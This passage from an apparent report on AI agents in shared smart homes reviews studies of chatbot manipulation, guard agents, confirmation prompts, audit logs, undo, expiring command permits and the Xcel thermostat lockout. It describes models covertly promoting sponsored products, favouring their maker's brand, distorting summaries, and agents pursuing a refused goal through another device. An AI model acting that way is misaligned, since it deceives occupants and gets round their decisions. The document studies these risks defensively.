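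Companies might avoid such tactics if they drove customers away, so the researchers showed the same replies to another 1,137 people and asked how they would react. The possessive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and warn others. The "one more thing" reply, the most effective tactic, did neither, so it was also among the safest for the company.

Companies that make home assistants earn money in other ways, and people rarely say goodbye after asking an assistant to switch off a lamp. The result applies most directly to assistants that chat, as the newer ones do. A speaker that says "Before you go to bed, there's something about your heating bill" uses the same hook.

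### Selling through conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested selling more directly. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one to keep, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column scores how well people could name the sponsored books afterwards. Someone who had noticed nothing would score zero.

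| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Chose one | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The results didn't differ reliably between the five models, so a household can't count on its choice of model to protect it from an operator's sales instructions. With labels, the figure fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop small enough to be chance, so telling people about an influence may not free them from it. People might resist harder over a boiler than over a minor purchase like an e-book. But the participants spent only one session with a stranger's chatbot, whereas a home agent has months to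 learn what Ana responds to.

A model can favour the company that made it without being instructed to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts and used other models to judge the answers for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. On average, 48% of the answers showed the behaviour under test, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Bias towards the developer's brand appeared in 29% of the relevant answers overall, but in 64% of GPT-4's. The most common behaviour, at 79%, was "sneaking", in which a model changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. A home agent could do the same when summarising the day's camera clips.

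The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, so the 48% figure doesn't measure how often people met it in ordinary use. All 14 models date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have since replaced them. The benchmark is better evidence of differences between developers, since models from the same company tended to score alike.

### Noticing manipulation

Shi and colleagues studied whether people can spot manipulation by chatbots. They interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29, showed them 11 pairs of chatbot replies, each with one manipulative and one neutral reply, and asked whether anything felt manipulative. Participants caught an average of about 7.5 of the 11 manipulative replies. Thirty-one objected to the lamps for sale in the bedroom scenario, but only 17 objected to excessive flattery and 19 to padding that prolongs a conversation. People missed the flattery and padding because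 they expect a chatbot to be polite and wordy.

Salvi and colleagues' shoppers did much worse, and only 22.3% of those facing the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. This is probably because Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one and had an interviewer asking about manipulation, whereas the shoppers were trying to find a book. When Ana asks about her heating, she is in the shoppers' position, and nobody shows her how an agent with no stake in it would have replied.

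### Influence through light and temperature

There appears to be no published trial in which an AI agent used light, temperature or sound to change what people did in a home. Suman and colleagues simulated the occupants in software. The claim that an agent could manipulate people in this way is therefore inferred from other evidence.

In 1982 the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman reported that a supermarket sold about 38% more when it played slow background music than when it played fast music. A person chose that music, and the shoppers had come to buy things anyway, but the result still shows that a setting most people ignore can change what they do. An agent in a home could vary such settings for one person at a time and record what that person did next.

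An agent may have limited power to manipulate people through heating and lighting alone. People notice cold and can usually reach the thermostat. Dim light may make somebody sleepy, but it won't make them want a particular lamp. The most likely abuse is a combination, in which the agent adjusts the room to make a person tired or comfortable and then makes a spoken request. Nobody has measured how well this combination works.

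### An interface that warns about manipulative replies

Since people seldom notice manipulation while they are busy, a second AI could watch for it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one as a cartoon dog beside the chat window. After each chatbot reply, a separate model (Llama 3.3, which anyone can download) checks the exchange for five kinds of manipulation. If it finds one, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and asks a question meant to make the user reconsider. The dog doesn't change the reply or recommend an answer.

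The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, 30 in each of five groups. Each participant used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The chatbot used a scripted tactic in 10 of its 28 replies, and the participant made a choice after each of those 10.

| What the group received | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| A briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
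| The briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the group that got dismissable warnings differed reliably from the group that got no help. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without help picked it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. The researchers had expected that making people write an answer would protect them most, but they could detect no added protection from it.

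The warnings changed people's decisions but didn't make them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious messages throughout, yet 80% never flagged a scripted one, and those who received warnings didn't report more manipulation afterwards. A warning may be enough to make someone hesitate, but it might also make them reject whatever the chatbot suggests. The published comparison can't rule this out because it covers only the choices where the chatbot was steering people wrongly. A guard agent that made an occupant distrust good advice about a frozen pipe would score just as well. The choices also had no real consequences for participants.

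### Scam calls, scam messages and household privacy

A home agent that answers the phone or reads messages could also warn about fraud. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) found that AI-generated help made people significantly better at recognising scam messages, especially the kinds they struggle to spot unaided, such as fake job adverts. People who were already good at spotting scams rated the help as more useful, while participants under 25, who were worst at recognising job scams, thought less of the help with them.

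Researchers have mostly used simulations to study scam phone calls. In an experiment described in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), one group heard a staged fraud call with no alert, another got a single warning when the caller asked for financial details, and a third saw software predict the caller's next line throughout. Prediction is attractive because a caller who says the predicted line gives the listener a reason to hang up that doesn't depend on trusting the software. But a simulation can't reproduce the panic of a real call, and there seems to be no published trial of a scam-call guard in people's homes. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) treats the user test of its detector as exploratory feedback, not a controlled evaluation.

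*Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) describes focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about callers who use AI to imitate a relative, often a grandchild in trouble. The participants frequently relied on people they trust to detect scams. A home agent could support that habit by offering to ring the real grandchild on a saved number, which is more reliable than analysing the caller's voice.

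AI could also help people protect their privacy inside the home. Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues (2025), in *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes*, interviewed 23 users, developers, designers and regulators, using an Alexa speaker connected to ChatGPT as a demonstration. Participants wanted live alerts about data collection, plain explanations of settings, and voice access for people without an account, who could then ask a speaker what the camera stores. The study didn't test whether such a helper protects anyone. The researchers also warn that a helper that adapts to the household may adapt to whoever already has power in it.

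### False alarms

The dog's classifier matched the script 92% of the time when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment. In the group with dismissable warnings, the dog caught roughly 87% of the scripted tactics but also barked at about 23% of the non-manipulative replies. Most warnings were still correct because more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative by design.

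A normal conversation would contain far fewer manipulative tactics. If one reply in 50 were manipulative, a guard with those error rates would give about 17 correct warnings and 220 false ones in 1,000 replies. Ana would switch it off within a week or start ignoring it, as people do with any warning that keeps repeating. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but the false-alarm rate has to fall a long way. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025) found that models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 65.2% and 89.7% at detecting manipulative text. They were consistently weak on tactics that undermine people's autonomy, the ones a home guard most needs to catch.

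A guard agent could reduce false alarms by staying silent until a conversation turns to money, passwords, a new contract or a change in who has access to the house. It would then miss flattery and padding, which do less harm.

### Overprotection

Suppose Ana's father lives with her and has a new friend who phones every evening. The guard agent detects talk of loneliness and a loan and classifies the friend as a scammer. If it blocks the calls and is wrong, it has cut Ana's father off from his only regular company. If it reports him to Ana, he may stop talking on the phone at all. Either way, the software has started managing his relationships, which would be useful to a relative who wants to control him.

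The guard should therefore warn the person on the call and leave the decision to them. It can slow down an irreversible step, for instance by suggesting a day's wait before sending money, and it can contact a relative the person chose in advance. If dementia has left the person unable to judge such a call, someone other than the account holder should help set stricter rules. In the dog experiment, more than half of the steered choices still matched what the chatbot was promoting. Warnings alone will therefore fail some people, but adults are entitled to make bad decisions about their friends.

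### A guard that listens to everything

Software that detects phone scams has to listen to the whole call, including the other person, who has not agreed to this. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a study of scam detection that runs entirely on the phone. The study's title quotes a user as saying they "still feel like being wiretapped". The feeling is reasonable, because keeping the audio on the phone stops a company from collecting it, but the software still listens to the call. Google's scam detection for calls on Pixel phones is off by default, and when it is on, it beeps to alert the other person.

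A guard agent that listens through the speakers of a shared house would also hear Chloe and Dev. Attaching it to one person's calls and messages would be better, because it would then listen only where that person has allowed it.

A second danger is that the guard learns which occupants are easy to manipulate. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the steering and less likely to report it. The link was modest, and the researchers measured trust only after the task. But a guard that read everyone's conversations could identify who is easiest to steer, and sellers would pay for that list. The researchers conclude that such a monitor must run on the user's own device, but their prototype still sends the text to a server they control.

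### A guard from the company it should watch

Amazon or Google could add a manipulation warning to its own assistant, with better access to the conversation than any outsider has, but it would then have to warn customers about its own sales. Kran and colleagues found a small sign that a company's model might be lenient toward its own assistant. When they used Google's Gemini as one of three judges of brand bias, it rated answers from Gemini models as less deceptive than the other two judges did. This could happen without Google intending it.

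An independent guard avoids that conflict, but somebody has to pay for it. A subscription would exclude many of the people who need it. A bank might be a suitable sponsor for scam protection, because British banks have had to reimburse most victims of fraudulent transfers since October 2024 and so lose money when a scam succeeds. A bank has no such reason to guard Ana against an overpriced heating plan, and she may not want the bank reading her messages.

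An independent guard can also do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own tool as a second layer of persuasion that redirected people without their noticing, and they want outside audits of both the monitor and the chatbot. A guard that also acts for its user can itself be manipulated. *SusBench* (2025) planted nine kinds of dark pattern on 55 consumer websites to test whether AI agents still follow the user's wishes, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite experiments in which agents followed such patterns.

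### Limits on steering

Rules that remove an agent's opportunity to steer occupants protect a household better than guard agents, which make mistakes, or labels, which barely work. EU law already bans some manipulative AI, but software also needs rules it can apply to individual commands.

The agent shouldn't change the light, heat, sound or locks to sell something, or announce offers through the speakers unless asked. The platform can enforce much of this by separating the part that controls devices, which never receives a sponsor's instructions, from the part that discusses products, which has no device tools. The defences against planted text use the same separation. The agent could still remind occupants that the boiler needs a service, but the reminder couldn't name a firm that paid for the mention.

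When a device makes a change nobody asked for, it should state the reason. A thermostat could show "22 to 20, energy supplier's request, until 8 pm" or "18 to 20, Ana's schedule". Ordinary software should write the reason from whatever triggered the change, because a model asked to explain itself can produce a plausible but false reason, and explaining would give it another chance to persuade occupants. If there is no permitted trigger, the change doesn't go through. Announcing a reason every time a lamp changes would be too intrusive, so for lights it is enough that people can look the reason up.

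A home can reveal that somebody slept badly, has been crying or has just had an argument. The platform shouldn't pass such inferences to anything that chooses sales offers. If Ben says he can't sleep and asks which lamp to buy, the agent may use what he said. But a model can also infer his mood from his wording, without any sensor. A second rule, that the agent makes no offers unless somebody has raised the subject of buying, covers part of that gap. It would also rule out most attempts to prolong a conversation with "one more thing". In any case, an agent should stop talking when a person ends the conversation, unless there is a danger such as a gas leak.

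An agent should treat a refusal as lasting. If Ben turns the heating back up, the agent should leave it there for the evening and not ask him again the next night to lower it. Repeated requests work by tiring people out, and an agent can keep making them indefinitely.

These rules shouldn't prevent people from asking an agent to influence their own behavior. Ben might want the agent to dim his bedroom lights at 11 pm because he stays up too late. He chose the goal and can cancel the routine, so this is closer to setting an alarm clock than to manipulation. The same routine in the living room would also affect Chloe, who didn't ask for it.

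The rules also have a drawback, because advertising keeps products cheap. Some people would accept an agent that advertises lamps in exchange for a free subscription, and a ban would take that choice away. Ana may reasonably make that bargain for her own phone, but in the hallway and the kitchen the advertising would also reach Ben, Chloe and Dev, who would not get the discount.

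## Confirmation, records, undo and manual override

An agent that obeys every rule described so far will still sometimes mishear a request or act on a wrong arrival time. Somebody in the house may stop the mistake by refusing to confirm it, find it later in a record, or undo it. If these fail, they need a switch or a key that the agent can't affect.

### When the agent should ask first

One simple rule is for the agent to ask for confirmation when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the burden of interrupting someone. If the agent asked before every action, it would be more trouble than a light switch, and if it never asked, people would be left to discover its mistakes.

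**ask if *p* × *H* > *c***

Here *p* is the chance that the action isn't what the person wanted, *H* is the average harm if it isn't, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. All three are estimates, and the figures below are only illustrative. Suppose an interruption costs 10 pence of somebody's time and patience.

Switching on the wrong lamp causes perhaps 20 pence of annoyance. If the agent picks the wrong lamp once in 100 requests, the expected harm is 0.2 pence, so it should act without asking. It should ask only when it is more likely to be wrong than right, for instance when somebody says "the bedroom" in a house with three bedrooms.

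Suppose one in 50 wrong unlockings of the front door leads to a £5,000 burglary, so the average harm from a wrong unlocking is £100. At the same 1% error rate, the expected harm is £1 per unlocking, ten times the 10p cost of asking. Acting without asking would make sense only if the agent were wrong less than once in 1,000 unlockings.

Both *p* and *H* vary. Once the agent has read outside text, its ordinary error rate understates the risk, because a thief may have planted an instruction there and chosen when it takes effect. Unlocking the door at 6 pm with Ana on the step is much safer than unlocking it at 3 am. Software outside the model should check the time, Ana's location and what the agent has read, because a model's output may be confident and wrong.

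### People approve prompts without reading them

The rule depends on whoever answers the prompt noticing the error. The best measurements of this come from programmers, whose agents ask permission to run commands. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure might only mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, so Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

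Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so people guarding their own front door would probably do better. These caveats explain the drop over a session less well. A household that approved 40 actions a day would reach 50 prompts on the second day, though a night's sleep may restore some attention.

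In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use the automated check by default. If Ana connects Claude to her house now, it may raise the heating without asking permission, which it used to do first. The check is meant to block irreversible or destructive actions, but the published tests used Claude Code on programming and browser tasks, so they don't show how it would handle a command to unlock a front door.

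Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The participants had not asked for seven of the actions, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. One group decided on every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

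The group that decided on every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, the group helped by a model blocked 54%, and the group that wrote its own rules blocked 40%. The rules were mostly cautious, with 114 of 140 set to "ask", but the people who wrote them approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Perhaps people who have written a rule take the prompt as a sign that it is working. The comparison is rough, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw, and nobody was spending real money. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a household can't judge its protection by how safe the settings feel.

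Many permission prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 research proposals and five commercial agents. It finds that the only alternative to prompts that companies offer is often an automatic reviewer that users have little control over.

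If a person catches only some of the agent's errors, asking for confirmation removes only that share of the expected harm. The agent can also refuse to unlock the door, in which case somebody has to use a key, an inconvenience that might be valued at 50 pence. The table shows the average cost per request.

| What the agent does | Person catches 90% of errors | Person catches 13.6% of errors |
|---|---|---|
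| Unlocks without asking | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| Asks first | £0.20 | £0.96 |
| Refuses | £0.50 | £0.50 |

Asking is best if Ana reads the prompt, but if she approves by habit, asking is barely better than acting without asking, and refusing is best. For a resident who can't turn a key, refusing does far more than 50 pence worth of harm. Each needless prompt about a lamp also makes the prompt about the door less useful. In Yan's first group, a decision took about 8 seconds on average, so 40 prompts a day would take more than five minutes, but the lost attention matters more than the time.

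### What a useful prompt contains

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information Ana needs. Turning off the hallway camera is harmless on most days, but it may not be if the agent has just emailed a stranger that the house is empty. A confirmation prompt therefore has to describe the consequences of the action and what led up to the request.

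*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a confirmation prompt give a plain summary, the agent's reasons, a choice to approve, reject or modify, and what happens if nobody answers. The agent should then pause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that the prompt could show whether anyone can recover from the action. Ana's prompt might read "Unlock the front door for five minutes. Source: an entry in Ben's calendar. Chloe is at home. If nobody answers, the door stays locked." She can then ring Ben to ask whether he wrote the entry.

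Waiting for confirmation can cause harm. If the agent needs Ana's approval to turn the heating back on after a weekend away and she is asleep, Chloe is left cold, so the minimum temperature has to apply while the agent waits.

People seem to think harder about plans than about single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented but only 3% of individual requests. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a home agent that asks users to approve a plan. When asked to make the bedroom ready for sleep, it lists its proposed changes to the air conditioner, humidifier and lamp, marks the choices it is unsure of, and asks for a single review before acting. The 15 people who tested it reported less mental effort than with existing systems. But one approval can install a rule that runs every night, so the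 plan should include how often each action will happen.

A refusal also needs to cover more than one command. Some participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* found that agents went further than they had expected without breaking any permission. Agents commonly try another way to do the same thing after a refusal. If Ana refuses to let the agent turn up the boiler, it might switch on a fan heater through a smart plug. Her refusal should apply to heating the room with any device.

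### Asking the person who would bear the harm

In a shared home, *H* has to include harm to everybody, and the person answering the prompt may suffer none of it. Suppose Ana is leaving for the weekend and tells the agent to turn off the heating. The agent asks whether she is sure, and she says yes. Confirmation can only catch a misunderstanding of Ana's wishes, and the agent has understood them correctly. It hasn't asked Chloe, who is staying and knows what is wrong with the plan. Confirmation also fails if Ana wants Chloe to be cold, because a person who intends harm will confirm it.

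The agent should therefore ask the affected person when an action would mainly affect one identifiable occupant other than the requester and the harm to that person passes the threshold. Examples are turning off Chloe's radiator, sending someone a clip of Dev, or locking the front door while he is upstairs without a key. The affected person needs a way to answer without an account on Ana's system, such as a text message.

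Requiring everyone's approval for every action would be unworkable. If four people had to approve each change to the living-room heating, the temperature would hardly ever change, so the median rule and the fixed limits govern it instead. An occupant's veto should cover only their own room, data and ability to get in and out. There must also be an exception for urgent damage. If a pipe bursts in Chloe's room and she doesn't answer, the agent should shut off the water, because waiting would cause more damage.

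If Ben is afraid of Ana, his approval is weak evidence that he agrees, and asking for it may put him at risk. He therefore has to rely on limits that need nobody's approval, such as the minimum temperature.

### What the record should contain

If Chloe wakes up cold, she needs to find out whether Ana, Ben, a schedule or the energy supplier turned down the heating. A log entry with that information could look like this.

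| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 December, 3:04 am |
| Who asked | Ana's account, by typed message on 9 December |
| Which agent | Claude, through Ana's connection |
| What changed | Living-room heating, from 20 to 18 degrees |
| Why | Rule named "Away for the weekend" |
| Who approved it | Ana, when the agent created the rule |
| Result | Thermostat reported 18 degrees |

The platform has to write the log entry, because the thermostat receives the same command whether Ana or an agent sent it. When a smart speaker doesn't recognise a voice, the entry should say "unrecognised voice, kitchen". Writing "Ana" because the speaker is linked to her account would blame her for someone else's request.

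In HearthNet, the prototype that issues permits for each command, the agent that keeps the record can't issue commands and has no device passwords, so it has no actions of its own to hide. Zhan and colleagues report that it saved all 153 events in their tests, including the reasons for each decision.

### Who may read it

Log entries that show who turned down the heating also show when Chloe came home and went to bed. If Ana makes the bedroom lights come on at 3 am and blames the AI, Ben can use a full log to show that she did it, but Ana can also use that log to track his movements.

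The danger of keeping records is greatest where one person has power over another. Albayaydh and colleagues cite 328 complaints that the Jordanian organisation Tamkeen received in 2019 about problems such as withheld wages, confiscated passports and refused leave. A domestic worker who could copy the door log might use it to prove her hours, but if only her employer can read it, the employer can use it mainly to see when she went out.

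The simplest limit is to delete entries after a fixed time. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a surprising gas bill, but too short to show a pattern of control that built up over a year. The period could instead depend on the kind of entry. Entries about lamps and doors reveal people's daily movements, so the platform could keep them for only a few days or weeks. Entries about new accounts, door codes, agents and rules are rare and reveal little about anyone's day, and a person often needs them to prove misuse, so the platform could keep them for a year.

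Another limit lets people see only their own entries, which cover what they asked for and what happened to their room or their data. Chloe would see that the agent turned down her radiator at Ana's request, but not when Ben came in. The limit helps only if it also applies to the administrator. Ana would object that she needs everyone's entries to fix the system when it breaks, but she can do most repairs from fault reports that leave out names. The limit is harder to apply to shared devices. Everyone should be able to see which account changed the heating, but the same detail for the hallway light would show who was walking through the hall at midnight.

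Neither limit stops Ana from erasing an entry that embarrasses her, but software can reveal that she did. Each new entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, and every adult's phone keeps a copy of the latest code. If somebody deletes or edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. HearthNet stores its record in Git, a tool programmers use to keep every version of a file. Git works in a similar way, but whoever controls the computer can rewrite the history, so the copies on other people's phones are needed to reveal the change.

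Entries that nobody can delete conflict with Dev's right to have his data removed when he leaves the job. The platform can erase the contents and leave a stub showing that an entry existed and who removed it. Ana could still throw away the hub, but then the others would know that the record was gone.

The household needs all three limits, because each covers a gap in the others. If Ana searches clips of Ben, the log should also show him that she did. It should not record when he reads his own entries, because that would let Ana see that he had been checking.

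### What can be undone

To undo an action, the platform sets the device back to its previous value, so the record must include that value. A lamp changes back at once. A thermostat setting also changes back in seconds, but the room may take an hour or more to return to its earlier temperature. The platform can restore a camera clip the agent deleted only if it keeps deleted clips for a while before erasing them.

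Reversing a command doesn't always reverse its consequences. If the agent mistakenly unlocks the door at 3 am, it can lock it again, but that won't remove a burglar who has already come in. If it sends a neighbour a video of Dev, Ana can delete the original, but the neighbour will still have a copy.

A platform could hold the video clip for ten minutes so that Ana or the person in it can stop the transfer, just as some email services hold a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. The same delay would make remote unlocking useless to someone waiting outside. A door that relocks itself after a minute at least shortens the time when anyone can walk in.

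Undo can also cause mistakes. Suppose the agent raises the heating from 18 to 20 at eight o'clock, Ben sets it to 19 at nine, and Ana presses undo at ten. Restoring the old value would set it to 18 and cancel Ben's choice. If anyone has changed the device since the agent did, the software should ask before undoing. It should treat "Shut the house down for the night" as one request, so that one undo reverses all six changes. Undoing a rule means deleting it and reversing its latest run, since the earlier runs have already had their effects. All of this should work without a language model, because people will use undo when the model has just got something wrong.

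### Commands that expire

HearthNet applies a similar check before a device acts. Its permits, which Zhan and colleagues call leases, each record the device, the permitted range, the expiry time, the agent allowed to use the lease, a human-readable reason, and the versions of the household's policy and device state that the decision was based on.

Ana approves unlocking the door for a courier at 5:55 pm, but the network fails and the command doesn't arrive until 6:20. An ordinary system might unlock the door with nobody there. If the approval had a five-minute lease, the software that checks commands before they reach the lock would reject this one. If Chloe had come home and locked the door at 5:57, the software could reject the command even before the lease expired, because the lease would be based on outdated information about the door.

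To demonstrate this, Zhan and colleagues restarted an agent in the middle of a task. The agent then repeated a command from before the restart, using its old lease, and the system rejected it before any device moved. They report that the system rejected outdated commands in all five trials and expired or invalid leases in all five others, with no mistaken rejections. An ordinary task, preparing a house for a day of working from home, succeeded in four of five trials and failed once because an agent tapped the wrong icon in a phone app.

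Five trials are few, since a system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all five about 24% of the time. But the rejection only compares stored values, so it should behave the same way each time, whereas the agents' judgement about which of two conflicting requests should win may vary. The demonstrations leave larger gaps. The devices listed are lights, speakers, a camera and a television, with no lock or thermostat. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents may crash but won't cheat, and they leave out attackers who take over an agent or deliberately replay its commands. In a busy house the state changes constantly, so a check that included every lamp's state might reject good commands, and a test with about ten devices would be unlikely to reveal this.

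### Keys, dials and lens covers

A lease can stop a bad command, but it can't help someone who needs the heating on while the system is broken. In HearthNet, device control stays in the house but the language models run on companies' servers, so if the internet failed, the devices would still work but the agents couldn't reason about them. Each device in Ana's house needs a manual control and a sensible way of failing.

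| Device | Control by hand | If the agent or network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | Turn-knob inside, key outside | The bolt stays where it is and still opens by hand |
| Heating | Dial or buttons on the wall | The last schedule continues, within the fixed limits |
| Lights | Ordinary wall switch | They stay as they are |
| Camera | Cover that slides over the lens | It stops sending, and records only to storage inside the house |
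| Speaker | Switch that cuts power to the microphone | It stops listening |

Ben and Chloe each need a key. Some keyless locks have contacts for a 9-volt battery, so a code still works after the lock's own battery dies, but a code isn't a substitute for a key if Ana can cancel it. Chloe can see from the hallway whether a lens cover is closed, though the cover doesn't block sound and anyone can slide it open.

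A manual override has to act directly on the boiler or air conditioner, or on a simple circuit that nobody can change remotely. A dial that only sends a request to software isn't enough. In January 2016 Nick Bilton reported in the *New York Times* that a software fault had drained the batteries of Nest thermostats, leaving people in cold houses with wall controls that didn't work.

### The thermostats that Colorado customers couldn't change

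On 30 August 2022, with temperatures above 90°F (32°C), Tony Talarico tried to cool his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat showed an "energy emergency" message, and he could not change the setting from 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). The utility, Xcel Energy, had locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for several hours, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Some customers reported indoor temperatures of 88°F (31°C).

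Xcel adjusted the thermostats without an AI agent, through a programme called AC Rewards, which paid customers $100 to join and $25 a year to allow the changes. Colorado Public Radio (2022) reported that Xcel had made such changes 35 times in six years and had always let households override them. This time, after a large coal-fired generator failed suddenly, the company did not warn customers or let them override the change.

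Xcel replied that the programme was voluntary and that taking part "helps everybody". That is a serious argument because utilities that can't reduce demand may have to cut power to whole districts in turn, which stops everyone's air conditioning. But one person's enrolment bound everybody in the home, and Talarico said he had no idea the company could lock the thermostat. Denver7 later heard from a man who said he had never enrolled. A woman whose air conditioner Xcel controlled through an older programme had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought it was broken.

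Xcel agreed in 2022 that it should communicate better, and said that such events might become more frequent. The programme still exists. O'Connor (2026) writes in *Electricity Demand Response*, a briefing for Colorado's legislature, that Xcel expects a shortage of generating capacity and plans to cover it partly with such programmes. According to Greater Grid's sign-up page, customers can opt out of adjustments at any time, including at the thermostat.

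In August 2026, a video circulated in which a Colorado woman said a message from her thermostat, at 79°F, had told her that she was "not allowed" to lower it because the grid was under stress. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (2026) names AC Rewards as the programme, but The Daily Dot's *Colorado Woman's Smart Thermostat Warns Her Not to Lower AC* could not verify her account. She wanted an easier way to opt out for homes with babies or elderly people. If she was right, the small print may explain it. Xcel Energy once quoted terms to South Dakota's regulator that let customers opt out of "most" events and allowed it to remove people who abused the option.

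Other programmes promise more, such as the one run by We Energies in Wisconsin, which limits changes to 4°F for at most four hours and lets customers override them without penalty. In TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program*, one customer describes trying to lower the temperature during a heatwave. A message on the thermostat warned that she could lose her rewards, so she left it alone, and about 20 minutes later it showed 83°F (28°C). She could have overridden it without penalty, but the message led her to think otherwise. A bill in the Ohio House would guarantee customers in such programmes an override at all times.

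When an agent controls heating or cooling on a company's behalf, the safer design lets a manual change at the thermostat override the agent for the next few hours, no matter who enrolled the home. Talarico could then have cooled the house without asking who had signed the form. The screen should state exactly what an override costs, even if it costs nothing. Utilities would have less certainty, which they could allow for by enrolling more homes or paying less to those that override often.

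## What the law already requires and forbids

Xcel's customers couldn't lower their thermostats because, in most of those homes, someone had accepted the company's terms. Much of the law on connected homes gives rights to whoever signed, owns or pays. Ben, Chloe and Dev have rights too, but theirs come from laws on harassment, eviction, wiretapping and faulty products, most of which are older than the devices.

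### Cameras and the household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data others hold about them and often have it deleted. It doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and the UK kept this exemption after leaving the EU.

The leading case on the limits of the household exemption in EU data protection law is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). After several attacks on his family, Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house that recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When somebody broke a window with a catapult, the footage identified two suspects, one of whom questioned whether the camera was lawful. The Court held that filming even part of a public space is not a "purely" household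 activity, though an owner's interest in protecting his family still counts when a regulator decides whether the filming is lawful. The ruling interpreted a 1995 directive, and the GDPR repeats the exemption's wording.

If Ana's doorbell camera films the pavement, she has duties to the people who walk past, such as telling them about it. The hallway camera is different because it films indoors. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Case Studies CCTV* (2026) that the household exemption is "likely to apply" to indoor cameras that a homeowner checks by phone, if they film only inside the property and for household purposes. A stranger on the pavement may therefore have more data rights against Ana than Chloe does, though Chloe passes the hallway camera every day.

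Chloe and Dev can argue against this. The GDPR's introductory text limits the exemption to activity with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity" (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*). Chloe pays rent and Dev earns wages, so Ana's filming of them arguably has such a connection. Clarip's *EDPB Issues Guidance on Video Under GDPR* lists other factors for filming on private premises, including the relationship between the two people and the harm the filming could do. No EU court seems to have applied these factors to a lodger or a cleaner, so the point is unsettled. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a reform of the GDPR was still before the member states' governments in June 2026.

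The exemption covers Ana but not the companies that supply her devices. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, covers smart speakers in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). Under the guidelines, a provider must let everyone who uses an assistant see, correct and erase their data, whether or not they have an account, and should let them do it by voice. The EDPB also notes that recognising Ana's voice involves comparing it with other voices nearby, and it wants recognition to run only when a user asks for it.

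These guidelines give Dev a way to reach Amazon or Google without going through Ana. But they are the regulators' reading of the law, and a court could disagree. Dev would also have to convince a company that has no record of him that a particular recording contains his voice.

### Recording, harassment and coercive control

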